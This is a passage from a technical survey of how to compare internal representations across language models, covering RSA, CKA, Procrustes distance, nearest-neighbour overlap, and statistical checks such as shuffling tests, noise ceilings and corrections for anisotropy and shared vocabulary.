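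Opiełka and colleagues recorded the output of every attention head in four Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 models at the last token of each prompt. For each head, they built a similarity matrix from the cosine similarity between its outputs for every pair of prompts. They compared this with a hypothesis matrix that has a 1 where two prompts involve the same relation, whatever the format, and a 0 elsewhere. The Spearman correlation between the two matrices is the head's concept score. They computed a format score the same way, using a matrix with a 1 where two prompts are both open-ended or both multiple-choice.

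The concept and format scores have different maximums. Of the 550,725 pairs of prompts, 14 percent share a relation, which caps the concept score at about 0.60. About 56 percent share a question type, so the format score can reach 0.86. A head with a concept score of 0.4 and a format score of 0.5 would be closer to the ideal concept pattern than to the ideal format pattern. Two heads can still be compared directly on the same score.

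Opiełka and colleagues then tested whether the heads with the highest concept scores produce the model's answers. They gave the models prompts with scrambled examples, replaced one head's output with its average from intact prompts, and measured how much more probable the correct answer became. In all four models, none of the five heads with the largest effect was among the five with the highest concept scores. Even the top hundred heads by each measure had only between 6 and 39 in common.

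They added up the outputs of the heads with the highest concept scores and called the sum a concept vector, which differs from the averaged hidden states described earlier. They made a function vector from the heads with the largest effect on the answer. The concept vectors had higher concept scores than the function vectors, but this is partly circular because the heads were chosen for that score. Their steering tests give more independent evidence. They added each vector to the hidden state of Llama 3.1 70B on a prompt where the model would otherwise translate "salty" into French. Concept vectors for opposites raised the probability of "sweet" by 49 percentage points when they came from English prompts, 54 when they came from French prompts and 35 when they came from multiple-choice prompts. The function vector from English prompts raised it by 56 points, but the one from multiple-choice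 prompts mainly raised the probability of an opening bracket. A close match to a hypothesis matrix can thus identify information that is stable across formats, but it doesn't show that the model relies on that information to answer.

### Centred kernel alignment

Papers on language models often report other ways of comparing two sets of vectors alongside RSA. For these, it helps to stack each model's vectors into a matrix. Let $X$ hold model A's centred vectors and $Y$ model B's, with one row per concept and one column per coordinate. $X$ and $Y$ must have the same number of rows, but can have different numbers of columns.

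Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019), in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*, proposed centred kernel alignment, or CKA. Its linear version is:

$$\mathrm{CKA}(X,Y) = \frac{\langle XX^\top,\, YY^\top\rangle_F}{\lVert XX^\top\rVert_F\,\lVert YY^\top\rVert_F} = \frac{\lVert Y^\top X\rVert_F^2}{\lVert X^\top X\rVert_F\,\lVert Y^\top Y\rVert_F}$$

The similarity matrix $XX^\top$ contains inner products, which are cosines multiplied by the lengths of the two vectors. The numerator of the first fraction multiplies the two models' matrices entry by entry and adds up the results. The norm $\|\cdot\|_F$ is the square root of the sum of all squared entries, and dividing by it removes the effect of overall size. The second fraction gives the same number using the columns of $X$ and $Y$. Its numerator adds up the squared inner products between every coordinate of one model and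 every coordinate of the other.

CKA and RSA start from almost the same information. As *From Plato to Aristotle* (2026) sets out, the squared distance between two concepts follows directly from the matrix of inner products $K = XX^\top$:

$$D_{ij} = K_{ii} + K_{jj} - 2K_{ij}$$

Unlike RSA, CKA uses the similarity values themselves rather than their ranks. It also includes the diagonal, which contains the squared length of each vector, so longer vectors have more influence. CKA ranges from 0 to 1, whereas RSA scores can be negative, so a score of 0.5 doesn't indicate the same level of agreement on both measures.

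A single long vector can change CKA drastically. Klabunde and colleagues describe an experiment in which Davari and colleagues took two identical sets of vectors and moved one vector in one of the sets far enough to bring the CKA between them almost to zero. By contrast, in an RSA score over 171 emotions, moving one emotion's vector affects only 170 of the 14,535 pairs.

### Procrustes alignment

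RSA and CKA never match the two models' coordinates. Procrustes alignment does, through the best-fitting rotation or reflection $Q$:

$$d(X,Y) = \min_{Q^\top Q = I} \lVert XQ - Y\rVert_F = \sqrt{\lVert X\rVert_F^2 + \lVert Y\rVert_F^2 - 2\lVert X^\top Y\rVert_*}$$

Here $\lVert X^\top Y\rVert_*$ is the sum of the singular values of $X^\top Y$, which measure how strongly the two sets of points vary together along each of their best-matched directions. A distance of 0 means a rotation or reflection makes the two arrangements coincide. After centring, the joy, delight and grief triangles in the earlier example have a Procrustes distance of 0.

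The formula for $Q$ requires vectors with the same number of dimensions. Williams and colleagues suggest adding zeros to the shorter vectors or reducing the longer ones to their main principal components. For a set of 171 centred concept vectors, keeping 170 components preserves all the distances, because the vectors vary along at most 170 directions.

If one model's vectors are all twice as long as the other's, the Procrustes distance is large even though the shapes are the same. An angular version avoids this:

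$$\theta(X,Y) = \arccos\frac{\lVert X^\top Y\rVert_*}{\lVert X\rVert_F\,\lVert Y\rVert_F}$$

*Estimating Shape Distances on Neural Representations with Limited Samples* (2023) likens the two versions to the distance and the angle between two vectors. Doubling one vector changes the distance but not the angle. Both versions satisfy the triangle inequality. Wu and Khosla instead find $Q$ on one set of sentences, apply it to others, and score the fit by correlating the rotated vectors with the other model's vectors.

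Procrustes and CKA both depend on the singular values of $X^\top Y$. Procrustes adds them up, while CKA adds up their squares, which gives the strongest shared directions much more weight. Suppose each model's concepts vary along two directions, with 90 percent of the variance in the first and 10 percent in the second. The concepts' positions along the first direction match exactly across the two models, but their positions along the second are unrelated. CKA is 81/82, or about 0.99, while the cosine of the Procrustes angle is 0.90. A researcher who saw only the CKA would conclude that the models were nearly identical.

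Klabunde and colleagues describe experiments that show this difference. Ding and colleagues deleted principal components from a model's hidden states, which made its answers less accurate. CKA still indicated high similarity to the original when accuracy had dropped by more than 15 percent, while Procrustes distance tracked the changes in behaviour better. Emotions often vary most in pleasantness, so a high CKA might mean little more than that both models separate pleasant emotions from unpleasant ones.

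### Nearest-neighbour overlap

A different approach looks only at which concepts are closest to each other. For concept $i$, let $\mathcal{N}_k^A(i)$ be the set of its $k$ nearest neighbours in model A, not counting itself, and $\mathcal{N}_k^B(i)$ the corresponding set in model B. The mutual nearest-neighbour overlap is the average share of neighbours that the two sets have in common:

$$m_k = \frac{1}{nk}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \left|\mathcal{N}_k^A(i) \cap \mathcal{N}_k^B(i)\right|$$

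Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) popularised this measure in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, using the ten nearest neighbours among about a thousand images or captions. They had first tried CKA and found only a very weak trend towards alignment. They argued that CKA is too strict for their purpose, since it may not matter whether an orange and Bill Gates are exactly as similar in one model as in another.

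A score of 1 means that every concept has the same $k$ neighbours in both models, and 0 means that no concept has any neighbour in common. *Back into Plato's Cave* (2026) points out that the score must approach 1 as $k$ approaches the size of the whole set, because every other item is then a neighbour. Two unrelated arrangements of $n$ items have an expected overlap of $k/(n-1)$. With ten neighbours, this is 0.01 for 1,024 captions, 0.06 for 171 emotions and 0.5 for 21 emotions. An overlap of 0.5 would therefore be strong agreement for the captions but no better than chance for the 21 emotions.

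In the four-emotion example, the overlap is 1 at $k=1$ because both models pair happy with calm and sad with angry. At $k=2$ it is 0.75, barely above the chance level of 0.67. At $k=3$ it is 1 for any two models.

The measure also ignores the neighbours' order and distances, so the lists {a, b, c} and {c, a, b} count as identical, as Huh and colleagues note. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) introduces variants that also compare how near the neighbours are. Huh and colleagues also use an intermediate measure, which computes CKA over pairs that are neighbours in both models and becomes ordinary CKA when $k$ covers the whole set. Other researchers divide the number of shared neighbours by the number that appear in either set, so two sets of ten that share five neighbours score 0.33 instead of 0.5. Published overlaps are comparable only if they use the same formula,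 $k$ and number of items.

### What each measure ignores

A good measure should give the same score when two models differ only in ways that don't matter. Three kinds of difference are important here. A rotation or reflection turns or flips all the vectors together, and reordering the coordinates is one example. Uniform scaling multiplies every vector by the same number. A general linear map can also stretch some directions more than others, for instance by tripling the distance between pleasant and unpleasant emotions while leaving intensity unchanged.

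The table also includes canonical correlation analysis (CCA), which finds pairs of directions, one in each model, along which the models' representations of the inputs are most strongly correlated.

| Measure | Rotation or reflection | Uniform scaling | General linear map | What it emphasises |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RSA score (cosine and Spearman) | Ignored | Ignored | Detected | Order of all distances, with equal weight |
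| Linear CKA | Ignored | Ignored | Detected | Long vectors and the directions of largest variance |
| Procrustes distance | Ignored | Detected | Detected | Overall shape and size |
| Angular Procrustes | Ignored | Ignored | Detected | Overall shape |
| Nearest-neighbour overlap | Ignored | Ignored | Detected | Which items are closest |
| CCA | Ignored | Ignored | Ignored | All matched directions, with equal weight |

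Researchers have disagreed about whether a similarity measure should ignore any invertible linear map. Raghu and colleagues, who applied CCA to neural networks, argued that it should, because the next layer could undo the map and leave the network's output unchanged. Kornblith and colleagues gave two arguments against this.

They prove that a measure unaffected by invertible linear maps gives any two models the same score when the inputs' vectors are linearly independent, which requires at least as many coordinates as inputs. This is the same overfitting problem that led Hollowell to allow only a rigid map. With 171 emotions, CCA would score all the Gemma 2 models as identical, and this alone makes it unusable for most lists of concepts.

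Their other argument applies even with plenty of inputs. Networks trained from different random starting values develop similar large principal components, so how far a network spreads its inputs along each direction is a reproducible result of training. A measure that ignores stretching discards this information. The loss matters to a researcher comparing how models arrange concepts, but it may not matter to one who wants to know if a probe could read pleasantness from both models, regardless of how far apart the pleasant and unpleasant emotions lie. Williams and colleagues offer a compromise that partly evens out the variance across directions before the Procrustes step, with a setting that controls how much.

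Klabunde and colleagues report that no measure was consistently best in a benchmark of more than twenty, which covered models of images, text and graphs. Huh and colleagues found that most measures gave similar rankings across 78 vision models but differed more when comparing images with text. *A Unifying Framework for Concept-Based Representational Similarity* (Dhimoila, Picard and colleagues, 2026) points out that none of these scores identifies which features two models share.

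### Giving nearby pairs more weight

The RSA score counts all pairs of items equally, and in most sets nearly all pairs are far apart. Two models may therefore score high because they agree about broad groups, such as pleasant and unpleasant emotions, even if they disagree about finer distinctions within them. Nearest-neighbour overlap tests those finer distinctions, but on a different scale, so an RSA score of 0.8 and an overlap of 0.3 don't show whether two models agree better globally or locally.

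Wu and Khosla designed Neighbourhood-Weighted RSA to put both on one scale. It builds on the fact that Spearman's correlation is the Pearson correlation of ranks. Let $u_{ij}$ be the rank of the distance between inputs $i$ and $j$ in model A, and $v_{ij}$ its rank in model B, both over the full set of pairs. Each pair then gets a weight $W_{ij}$, which must not be negative. The weighted mean rank in model A is:

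$$\bar{u}_W = \frac{\sum_{i<j} W_{ij}\,u_{ij}}{\sum_{i<j} W_{ij}}$$

With $\bar{v}_W$ defined in the same way for model B, the score is the weighted correlation:

$$\rho_W = \frac{\sum_{i<j} W_{ij}\,(u_{ij}-\bar{u}_W)(v_{ij}-\bar{v}_W)}{\sqrt{\sum_{i<j} W_{ij}\,(u_{ij}-\bar{u}_W)^2}\;\sqrt{\sum_{i<j} W_{ij}\,(v_{ij}-\bar{v}_W)^2}}$$

If all the weights are equal, this is the ordinary RSA score, which Wu and Khosla call global RSA. Changing the weights changes how much each pair contributes but leaves the ranks fixed.

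Wu and Khosla use two kinds of weights. Binary weights are 1 if either member of a pair is among the $k$ nearest neighbours of the other in at least one of the two models, and 0 otherwise. Graded weights fall off smoothly with distance:

$$W_{ij} = \sqrt{e^{-D^A_{ij}/\tau}\,e^{-D^B_{ij}/\tau}} = e^{-(D^A_{ij}+D^B_{ij})/2\tau}$$

A small $\tau$ concentrates the weight on the closest pairs. As $\tau$ grows, or as $k$ reaches $n-1$, all the weights approach 1 and the score becomes global RSA.

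With the four emotions and $\tau = 0.5$, the weight is 0.74 for happy–calm, 0.45 for sad–angry and between 0.14 and 0.22 for the other four pairs. The score rises from 0.886 to 0.93 because the models agree about the two closest pairs. Binary weights are less informative for such a small set. At $k=1$, only happy–calm and sad–angry remain, and a correlation over two pairs can only be 1 or −1. At $k=2$, all six pairs are included.

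Wu and Khosla illustrate the method with two artificial cases, each with 20 points in 5 classes. In one case, the points within each class have the same arrangement in both models, but the classes are positioned differently relative to one another. Neighbourhood-Weighted RSA is 1.00 for $k$ up to 3, while global RSA is 0.14. If the classes have four points each, only 30 of the 190 pairs lie within a class, so the global score depends mostly on distances between classes.

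In the other case, the classes lie in the same places in both models, but the points within each class have swapped positions. The models share no fine structure, and the weighted score is −0.16 at $k=1$, but global RSA is still 0.93. A researcher using only the global score would rank this pair far above the pair with identical neighbourhoods.

The two cases show that the weighted score can be higher or lower than the global one, so a gap between them isn't built into the definition. Low values still need careful interpretation, because the weighting itself can lower the correlation. The binary weights keep a pair if it is close in either model, which excludes pairs that are far apart in both. Among the remaining pairs, those that are distant in one model tend to be close in the other, which lowers the correlation and probably explains why the score for the swapped points is below zero.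 The graded weights don't have this bias, because each is a product of one factor from each model. But both kinds of weights narrow the range of distances, which also tends to lower a correlation when the agreement is imperfect. On real language models, Wu and Khosla found much lower agreement in small neighbourhoods than overall, with both kinds of weights.

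## Separating real agreement from artefacts

A high similarity score doesn't always mean that two models arrange concepts alike. Wide vectors, texts with the same wording, or a short list of stimuli can all raise a score, and noise can lower it. Researchers can check for most of these problems by shuffling or resampling data they already have.

### Shuffling and resampling concepts

The usual p value for a correlation assumes independent data points, but the entries of a similarity matrix depend on one another. Jeong compares 21 emotions, so each emotion appears in 20 of the 210 pairs, and one misplaced vector affects 20 entries. For this reason, Jeong declines to give a p value for the RSA score of 0.813 between the instruct versions of Qwen 2.5 1.5B and Llama 3.2 3B. The title of the accompanying figure still includes one, 7.7 × 10⁻⁵¹, but it is invalid because it treats the 210 pairs as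 independent observations.

The Mantel test avoids the problem by shuffling concepts instead of pairs. The researcher randomly reassigns the concept names in one model, which reorders the rows and columns of its matrix together, and recomputes the score. Every shuffled matrix still describes the same set of points, so its entries depend on one another just as before. With $K$ shuffles, $s^{(k)}$ as the score after shuffle $k$ and $s$ as the observed score, the p value is:

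$$p = \frac{1 + \#\{k : s^{(k)} \geq s\}}{K + 1}$$

The four emotions in the earlier example had an RSA score of 0.886. If their six pairs were independent, 12 of the 720 possible orderings would score at least that high, giving p = 0.017. But the Mantel test reassigns the four names, which can be done in only 24 ways. Two of these score at least 0.886. One is the true assignment, and the other swaps happy and calm in model B and scores a perfect 1. The Mantel p value is therefore 2/24, or 0.083, and four concepts can never give a p value below 1/24. With 21 concepts there are about 5 × 10¹⁹ assignments, so researchers draw a random sample of them.

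Hollowell used this kind of shuffle to test a fitted map from the base Gemma 2 2B to the base Gemma 2 27B. After each of 10,000 shuffles of the target emotions, Hollowell refitted the map and counted how many held-out emotions landed nearest their own vector. No shuffle matched the real result, so p was about 0.0001, the smallest value that 10,000 shuffles can give. Such a result rules out only that the two arrangements are unrelated. Two models that agreed only on which emotions are pleasant would probably pass an RSA version of the test.

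A researcher can estimate a score's margin of error by repeatedly drawing a new list of concepts from the original, with replacement and of the same length, and recomputing the score each time. A concept drawn twice has a distance of 0 from its copy in both models. These pairs would inflate the agreement, so the researcher has to leave them out. The spread of the scores shows how much the result depends on the particular concepts in the list.

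Ignoring shared concepts can also make a test too strict. Hollowell tested whether the second principal component of the emotion vectors tracks human arousal ratings more closely in larger models. In the base models, the correlation rose by 0.168 from 2B to 27B. The planned test treated the two correlations as coming from separate sets of emotions and gave p = 0.24. Both correlations used the same 45 rated emotions, so much of their error was shared and cancelled in the difference. When Hollowell resampled those emotions for all the models together, the standard error fell to about a quarter of its earlier value and p fell to 0.00001. This p value accounts only for the choice of emotions, but the result also depended on the choice of layer. The increase shrank to 0.012 when the 2B model's vectors were taken from the next layer.

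### The noise ceiling

A score below 1 may reflect a real difference between two models or just the limited sample of texts behind each vector. To tell which, a researcher needs a noise ceiling, the score obtained by comparing a model with itself when its texts are resampled.

For each Gemma 2 model, Hollowell made a replicate by drawing 1,200 stories per emotion, with replacement, from the original 1,200 and recomputing the vectors. Repeating this 1,000 times gave 500 pairs of replicates. The table shows the results for these pairs alongside nine comparisons between models, three between a base model and its instruct version and six between models of different sizes. It also includes two other methods of comparison, one of which aligns the emotions' positions on the two main principal components. The other sorts the emotions into ten groups with k-means, a clustering method that starts from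 random points, and compares the groupings by the adjusted Rand index, which is 1 for identical groupings and about 0 for chance agreement.

| Comparison | Model with itself | Different models |
|---|---|---|
| Similarity matrices (1 = identical) | 0.9976 or higher in 95% of pairs | 0.9917 to 0.9964 |
| Positions on two components (0 = identical) | 0.0070 or lower in 95% of pairs | 0.0048 to 0.049 |
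| Ten emotion groups (1 = identical) | 0.66 to 0.72 across random starts | 0.53 to 0.81 |

All nine scores in the first row fall below the ceiling, so the models differ by slightly more than sampling noise. The ceiling may be slightly too low for this comparison, because the two replicates in a pair contain different draws of stories. The six Gemma models were all given the same stories, and the shared incidental content should raise their agreement.

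In the last row, an index of 0.6 between two models is close to the ceiling, since a single model reaches only about 0.7 with itself when the clustering is restarted. The groups have soft boundaries, and most of the disagreement comes from the clustering.

Hollowell compared the matrices using the cosine between their entries instead of Spearman's correlation. Centring brings the average entry close to 0, so this cosine is nearly a Pearson correlation. It gives more weight than Spearman's to the most similar and most opposite pairs, so 0.9976 can't serve as the ceiling for an RSA score in another study.

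When the noise in two models is independent, a ceiling also allows a rough correction. With $r_{AA}$ and $r_{BB}$ as each model's agreement with itself, the observed correlation is approximately:

$$r_{\text{observed}} \approx r_{\text{true}}\sqrt{r_{AA}\,r_{BB}}$$

If each model's self-agreement is 0.85, two models with identical arrangements would score about 0.85. Dividing an observed score of 0.75 by 0.85 gives an estimated true agreement of 0.88. This correction is less reliable when both models are tested on the same few texts, because their measurements then share some of the noise.

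Jeong's study has no noise ceiling. Jeong writes that the scores between families would be unusually high even for repeated runs of one model, but reports no such runs. The ceiling would probably be well below Hollowell's, because a few passages leave far more noise than 1,200 stories. If each emotion had only one passage, as Jeong's appendix suggests, the ceiling couldn't be estimated by resampling passages within each emotion.

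### Anisotropy

Jeong measured anisotropy as the mean cosine similarity between the hidden states of twenty unrelated neutral sentences, such as "Paris is the capital of France", at each model's analysis layer. The mean ranged from 0.49 in the instruct version of Mistral 7B to 0.997 in the base version of Gemma 3 1B. That Gemma model was also an outlier in the RSA results, scoring only 0.17 to 0.25 against the other eleven models.

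Jeong first tried to correct for anisotropy by rescaling each dissimilarity matrix, subtracting a baseline and dividing by the spread of the entries. Jeong then showed that this can't change the score. Let $X$ and $Y$ be the two models' lists of distances. Rescaling replaces each $x$ with $(x-a)/b$ and each $y$ with $(y-c)/d$, where $b$ and $d$ are positive. Pearson's correlation becomes:

$$r' = \frac{\mathrm{Cov}(X,Y)/(bd)}{(\sigma_X/b)(\sigma_Y/d)} = \frac{\mathrm{Cov}(X,Y)}{\sigma_X\,\sigma_Y} = r$$

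The constants $a$ and $c$ disappear because covariance and standard deviation depend only on differences from the mean, and $b$ and $d$ cancel. Spearman's correlation doesn't change either, because rescaling leaves the distances in the same order. Jeong suggests that a non-linear change to the entries could alter the score. This is true for Pearson's correlation, but Spearman's changes only if their order changes.

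A useful correction has to change the vectors before the researcher computes the cosines. One such correction, which Jeong mentions but did not try, removes the directions along which the hidden states vary most. Suppose the centred vectors are joy (5, 1), delight (−5, 1), grief (5, −1) and misery (−5, −1), where the first coordinate reflects sentence length and the second reflects pleasantness. Joy has a cosine of 0.92 with grief and −0.92 with delight. Removing the first coordinate changes these to −1 with grief and 1 with delight. This reverses the order of the pairs, so the RSA score with another model would change too. Hollowell's cleaning step makes this kind of correction by removing the main directions of neutral dialogues.

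High anisotropy in raw hidden states doesn't in itself imply a poor similarity matrix when the matrix is computed from centred concept vectors. Centring removes whatever the concepts' averages share, however large it is. In the earlier example, with joy at (10, 2) and grief at (10, −2), replacing 10 with 1,000 raises their cosine from 0.92 to 0.99999, but the centred vectors stay the same. Jeong concludes that RSA scores are unreliable when anisotropy exceeds about 0.95, but measures anisotropy on raw hidden states and computes the scores from centred concept vectors.

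Centring removes only the average of the shared component, which can still distort comparisons if its strength varies from text to text. If its length is about 1,000 and varies by 1 percent, this adds or subtracts 10 along one direction, enough to obscure an emotional difference of 2. Very large values also lose precision. Between 32,768 and 65,504, fp16 stores numbers in steps of 32, so rounding alone can shift a coordinate by up to 16.

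Either problem could have affected Gemma 3 1B base. Jeong took its vectors only about three layers before its fp16 values became invalid. If some coordinates had reached the tens of thousands at that point, their rounding errors could have exceeded the differences between emotions. The cosines between its emotion vectors have a standard deviation of 0.333, compared with 0.093 to 0.165 in the other models. This wide spread suggests that a few directions dominate the vectors and push the cosines towards 1 and −1.

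The instruct version of the same model is evidence against the 0.95 threshold. Its anisotropy is 0.982, yet it scores 0.53 to 0.63 with the instruct models of the other five families, which is too high for vectors that are mostly noise. No model in the study has an anisotropy between 0.854 and 0.982, so the data give no reason to choose 0.95 over any other value in that range. Anisotropy is better used as a reason for further checks.

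Jeong suggests one such check, extracting the base model's vectors again in bfloat16 or 32-bit precision. Another would be to estimate a noise ceiling by comparing vectors from one half of the passages with vectors from the other half. If the halves disagreed, the low scores would be noise, but if they agreed, Gemma 3 1B base would have a stable arrangement that differs from the other models'.

### Why wide vectors inflate CKA

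CKA can be high for two models that have nothing in common. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, trace this to the squared inner products in its numerator. With few inputs, each inner product differs slightly from zero by chance, and squaring prevents these differences from cancelling. For independent random vectors with widths $d_x$ and $d_y$, unit variance in every coordinate and $n$ inputs, they prove that:

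$$\mathbb{E}\left[\left\lVert \tfrac{1}{n-1}X^\top Y\right\rVert_F^2\right] = \frac{d_x d_y}{n-1}$$

For two models of equal width $d$ compared on $n$ concepts, the chance level of CKA is roughly $d/(n+d)$. This is 0.93 for 171 concepts and a width of 2,304, and 0.995 for 21 concepts and a width of 4,096.

Real concept vectors are less extreme because most of their variance lies along a few directions. If $\lambda_i$ is the variance along the $i$-th principal component, the participation ratio $P$ gives the effective number of directions. It is 1 when a single direction has all the variance and $k$ when $k$ directions share it equally. The average CKA over all possible shuffles of the concept names depends only on $P$ and $n$:

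$$P = \frac{\left(\sum_i \lambda_i\right)^2}{\sum_i \lambda_i^2}, \qquad \overline{\mathrm{CKA}}_{\text{shuffled}} = \frac{\sqrt{P_X P_Y}}{n-1}$$

Hollowell reports participation ratios of 6.9 to 8.4 for the Gemma 2 emotion vectors, so their chance CKA would be only about 0.04 to 0.05. Width affects chance CKA when the variance spreads over many coordinates, as it does in noisy vectors.

Width does not bias RSA scores on average. When a researcher shuffles the concept names, each pair is equally likely to take the place of any other, so the mean correlation is exactly 0. Gröger and colleagues classify RSA and Procrustes as geometric measures and argue that width affects measures of this type. This is true of Procrustes, but width can't change the mean score across shuffles when RSA uses a Spearman correlation over off-diagonal entries.

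The debiased version of CKA removes most of the inflation by leaving out the diagonal. Each input's similarity to itself is always positive, so the diagonals of two inner-product matrices always appear to agree. Let $\tilde{K}$ and $\tilde{L}$ be the two matrices with zeros on the diagonal, and $\mathbf{1}$ a column of ones. The unbiased estimate of the numerator is:

$$\widehat{H}(K,L) = \frac{1}{n(n-3)}\left[\mathrm{tr}(\tilde{K}\tilde{L}) + \frac{(\mathbf{1}^\top\tilde{K}\mathbf{1})(\mathbf{1}^\top\tilde{L}\mathbf{1})}{(n-1)(n-2)} - \frac{2\,\mathbf{1}^\top\tilde{K}\tilde{L}\mathbf{1}}{n-2}\right]$$

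This quantity estimates HSIC, the Hilbert–Schmidt independence criterion. The first term multiplies the off-diagonal entries of $K$ and $L$, and the other two centre the matrices without reintroducing the diagonal entries. Debiased CKA is $\widehat{H}(K,L)$ divided by the square root of $\widehat{H}(K,K)\,\widehat{H}(L,L)$, and it can be slightly negative.

*Centered Kernel Distance* (2026) proves that no estimator of CKA is unbiased in every case, so even debiased CKA can still be biased. Each of CKA's three terms has an unbiased estimate, but combining them in a ratio reintroduces some bias. The paper proposes a distance whose square has an unbiased estimator. *Estimating Neural Representation Alignment from Sparsely Sampled Inputs and Features* (2025) analyses another bias, which arises when researchers record only some of a network's units. This bias matters for brain recordings but hardly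 for language models, where researchers normally use every coordinate.

### Calibrating a score by shuffling

Debiased CKA corrects only CKA. Gröger and colleagues propose a calibration that works for any similarity measure. They shuffle the order of the inputs in one model many times, recompute the score, and take a high percentile of the results, such as the 95th, as a threshold $\tau$. For a measure with a maximum of 1, the calibrated score is:

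$$s_{\text{cal}} = \max\left(0,\; \frac{s-\tau}{1-\tau}\right)$$

A CKA of 0.95 falls to 0.29 if the threshold is 0.93, but stays at about 0.95 if the threshold is 0.05.

The method also corrects for searching over layers. Researchers often compare every layer of one model with every layer of another and report the highest score. Two 26-layer models have 676 pairs of layers and two 46-layer models have 2,116, so deeper models are more likely to produce a high score by chance. Gröger and colleagues show that the expected inflation is at most proportional to $\sqrt{\log M}$ for $M$ pairs. That bound is only 8 percent higher for the 46-layer models, but searching even 676 pairs can noticeably inflate the highest score.

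The maximum similarity across layers can be calibrated by applying the same shuffle to every layer of a model and taking the maximum again after each shuffle. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* adopts this procedure and explains that a common shuffle preserves the relationships between layers of the same model while breaking those between models. Jeong and Hollowell don't need this correction for their main comparisons, because neither chose a layer by how well it matched another model.

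Gröger and colleagues used calibration to re-examine the claim by Huh and colleagues that vision and language models become more alike as they grow. The trend largely disappeared for global measures such as CKA, but significant agreement remained for nearest-neighbour overlap. This agreement covered which items are neighbours but not the distances between them. Gröger and colleagues conclude that models converge on shared neighbourhoods rather than a shared global arrangement.

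This seems to conflict with Wu and Khosla's results for pairs of language models. On web text, their weighted RSA score was about 0.10 in the smallest neighbourhoods and about 0.53 over all pairs. But Gröger and colleagues mainly asked whether agreement between images and text grows with model size, while Wu and Khosla asked whether two given language models agree more about near or distant pairs. Two models can also share many neighbours while ranking the distances to them differently. The calibrated result therefore weakens the case that scale makes models converge globally, but it doesn't show that language models lack a common global arrangement.

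### When CKA cannot tell families apart

CKA can also be too high to be useful, even when the agreement is real. In *Symmetric Divergence and Normalized Similarity*, Wang and Hu (2026) compared the last token's hidden state at layer 6 across 17 language models, using 1,000 question–answer pairs from TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. Most pairs of models without a Llama model had a CKA above 0.8, which made it hard to distinguish families such as Qwen, Mistral and InternLM.

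DeepSeek trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on the output of its larger R1 model. CKA unexpectedly showed little similarity between the resulting model and the Qwen2.5 family.

Wang and Hu propose Normalized Topological Similarity. For each model, they join all the inputs into a tree with the smallest possible total distance. They then pool the links from both trees and compute the Spearman correlation between the two models' distances over those links. The result is an RSA score restricted to at most 1,998 of the 499,500 input pairs. The scores were more spread out than the CKA scores, and by this measure the distilled model was close to the Qwen2.5 family.

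This doesn't establish that Wang and Hu's measure is better than CKA. They standardised each coordinate before computing their own measure, which reduces the influence of a few very large coordinates. Applying the same step before CKA might have changed its results too. They also chose layer 6 because it separated the models best. A shared origin doesn't guarantee that two models' hidden states are arranged similarly, since training on R1's output may really have moved them.

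Shuffling the order of the inputs for one model would help explain the saturated CKA scores. If the scores stayed high, the cause would be wide vectors and too few inputs. If they fell close to 0, the models would share some real structure, though possibly along only one or two dominant directions.

### Agreement that comes from shared words

Even a well-calibrated similarity score may reflect the texts more than how the models process them. Stories about grief contain words such as "funeral" and "tears", and every model receives those same words as input. Two models could therefore score as similar on these stories even if they represent nothing beyond vocabulary.

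Hollowell tested how well emotions could be matched across topics using only word frequencies, with no language model. Stories on 50 of the 100 topics gave one set of emotion vectors, and stories on the other 50 gave another. For 87.7 percent of emotions in one direction and 88.3 percent in the other, the nearest vector in the other set belonged to the same emotion, compared with 0.6 percent expected by chance. Removing single-word emotion names made no difference. Word frequencies did as well as mapping one model's emotion vectors onto another's with the same split of topics, so a successful match between two models is weak evidence that they represent what happens in the stories.

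The emotion vectors that Hollowell built from the embedding tables alone give a second baseline. For all six Gemma 2 models, the table shows how strongly the two main components of these vectors, after cleaning, correlate with human ratings, alongside the same correlations at the analysis layer.

| Human rating | Embedding table | Analysis layer |
|---|---|---|
| Pleasantness | 0.48 to 0.51 | 0.71 to 0.78 |
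| Arousal | 0.13 to 0.18 | 0.36 to 0.67 |

The embedding tables also agree with one another. Hollowell fitted rigid maps between them, and in all thirty ordered pairs of models, every held-out emotion's mapped vector was closest to the vector for the same emotion in the target model. The median cosine between a mapped vector and its target was 0.94 to 0.96, compared with 0.97 to 0.98 at the analysis layer. Much of the arrangement that the Gemma 2 models share is therefore present before the first layer.

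This is still a kind of agreement between models, because training determines the embeddings. Two embedding tables can both place "tears" near "sorrow" because the models learned similar word meanings. But models can agree in this way without combining words into an understanding of a passage. The Gemma 2 models also share a tokenizer, so their tables may match better than those of models from unrelated families.

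The deeper layers account for most of the link with arousal and for a further rise of 0.21 to 0.29 in the correlation with pleasantness. Arousal may depend more on context, since what comes before "she stood at the door" can make it calm or tense. Hollowell did not test whether the direction for pleasantness at the analysis layer is new or is the one from the embedding table, which the residual stream could simply carry forward.

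A researcher can build a similarity matrix from word frequencies and ask how much agreement remains after accounting for it. If $r_{AB}$ is the correlation between the two models' matrices, and $r_{AW}$ and $r_{BW}$ are their correlations with the word matrix, the partial correlation is:

$$r_{AB\cdot W} = \frac{r_{AB} - r_{AW}\,r_{BW}}{\sqrt{(1-r_{AW}^2)(1-r_{BW}^2)}}$$

If $r_{AB}$ is 0.90 and both word correlations are 0.80, the remaining agreement is 0.72. If the word correlations are 0.94, the remaining agreement is 0.14. A score of 0.90 could therefore reflect mostly vocabulary or mostly something else.

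Wu and Khosla instead changed the texts. Their counterfactual RSA keeps most of a sentence's words but alters its meaning or structure, then tests whether agreement falls. Model A reads the original sentences. For model B, each distance runs from an original sentence $x_i$ to an altered sentence $g(x_j)$:

$$D^{B,g}_{ij} = d\big(f_B(x_i),\, f_B(g(x_j))\big)$$

Here $f_B$ gives model B's vector for a sentence. The score is the Spearman correlation between these distances and model A's ordinary ones, excluding pairs with $i = j$. If the agreement depended only on the retained words, the score would barely change. Changes to logical scope, such as which part of a sentence "not" applies to, reduced agreement most. Changes to who did what to whom, grammatical structure or discourse order had much smaller effects.

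Wu and Khosla also compared models on groups of sentences that express the same meaning in different words. The average RSA score between models was 0.50 within these groups, about the same as the 0.48 across sentences with different meanings. Models' representations can therefore agree as closely on differences in wording as on differences in content. One reason may be that Wu and Khosla averaged the hidden states of all the tokens in a sentence, which gives individual words a large influence on the result.

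## How closely model families agree

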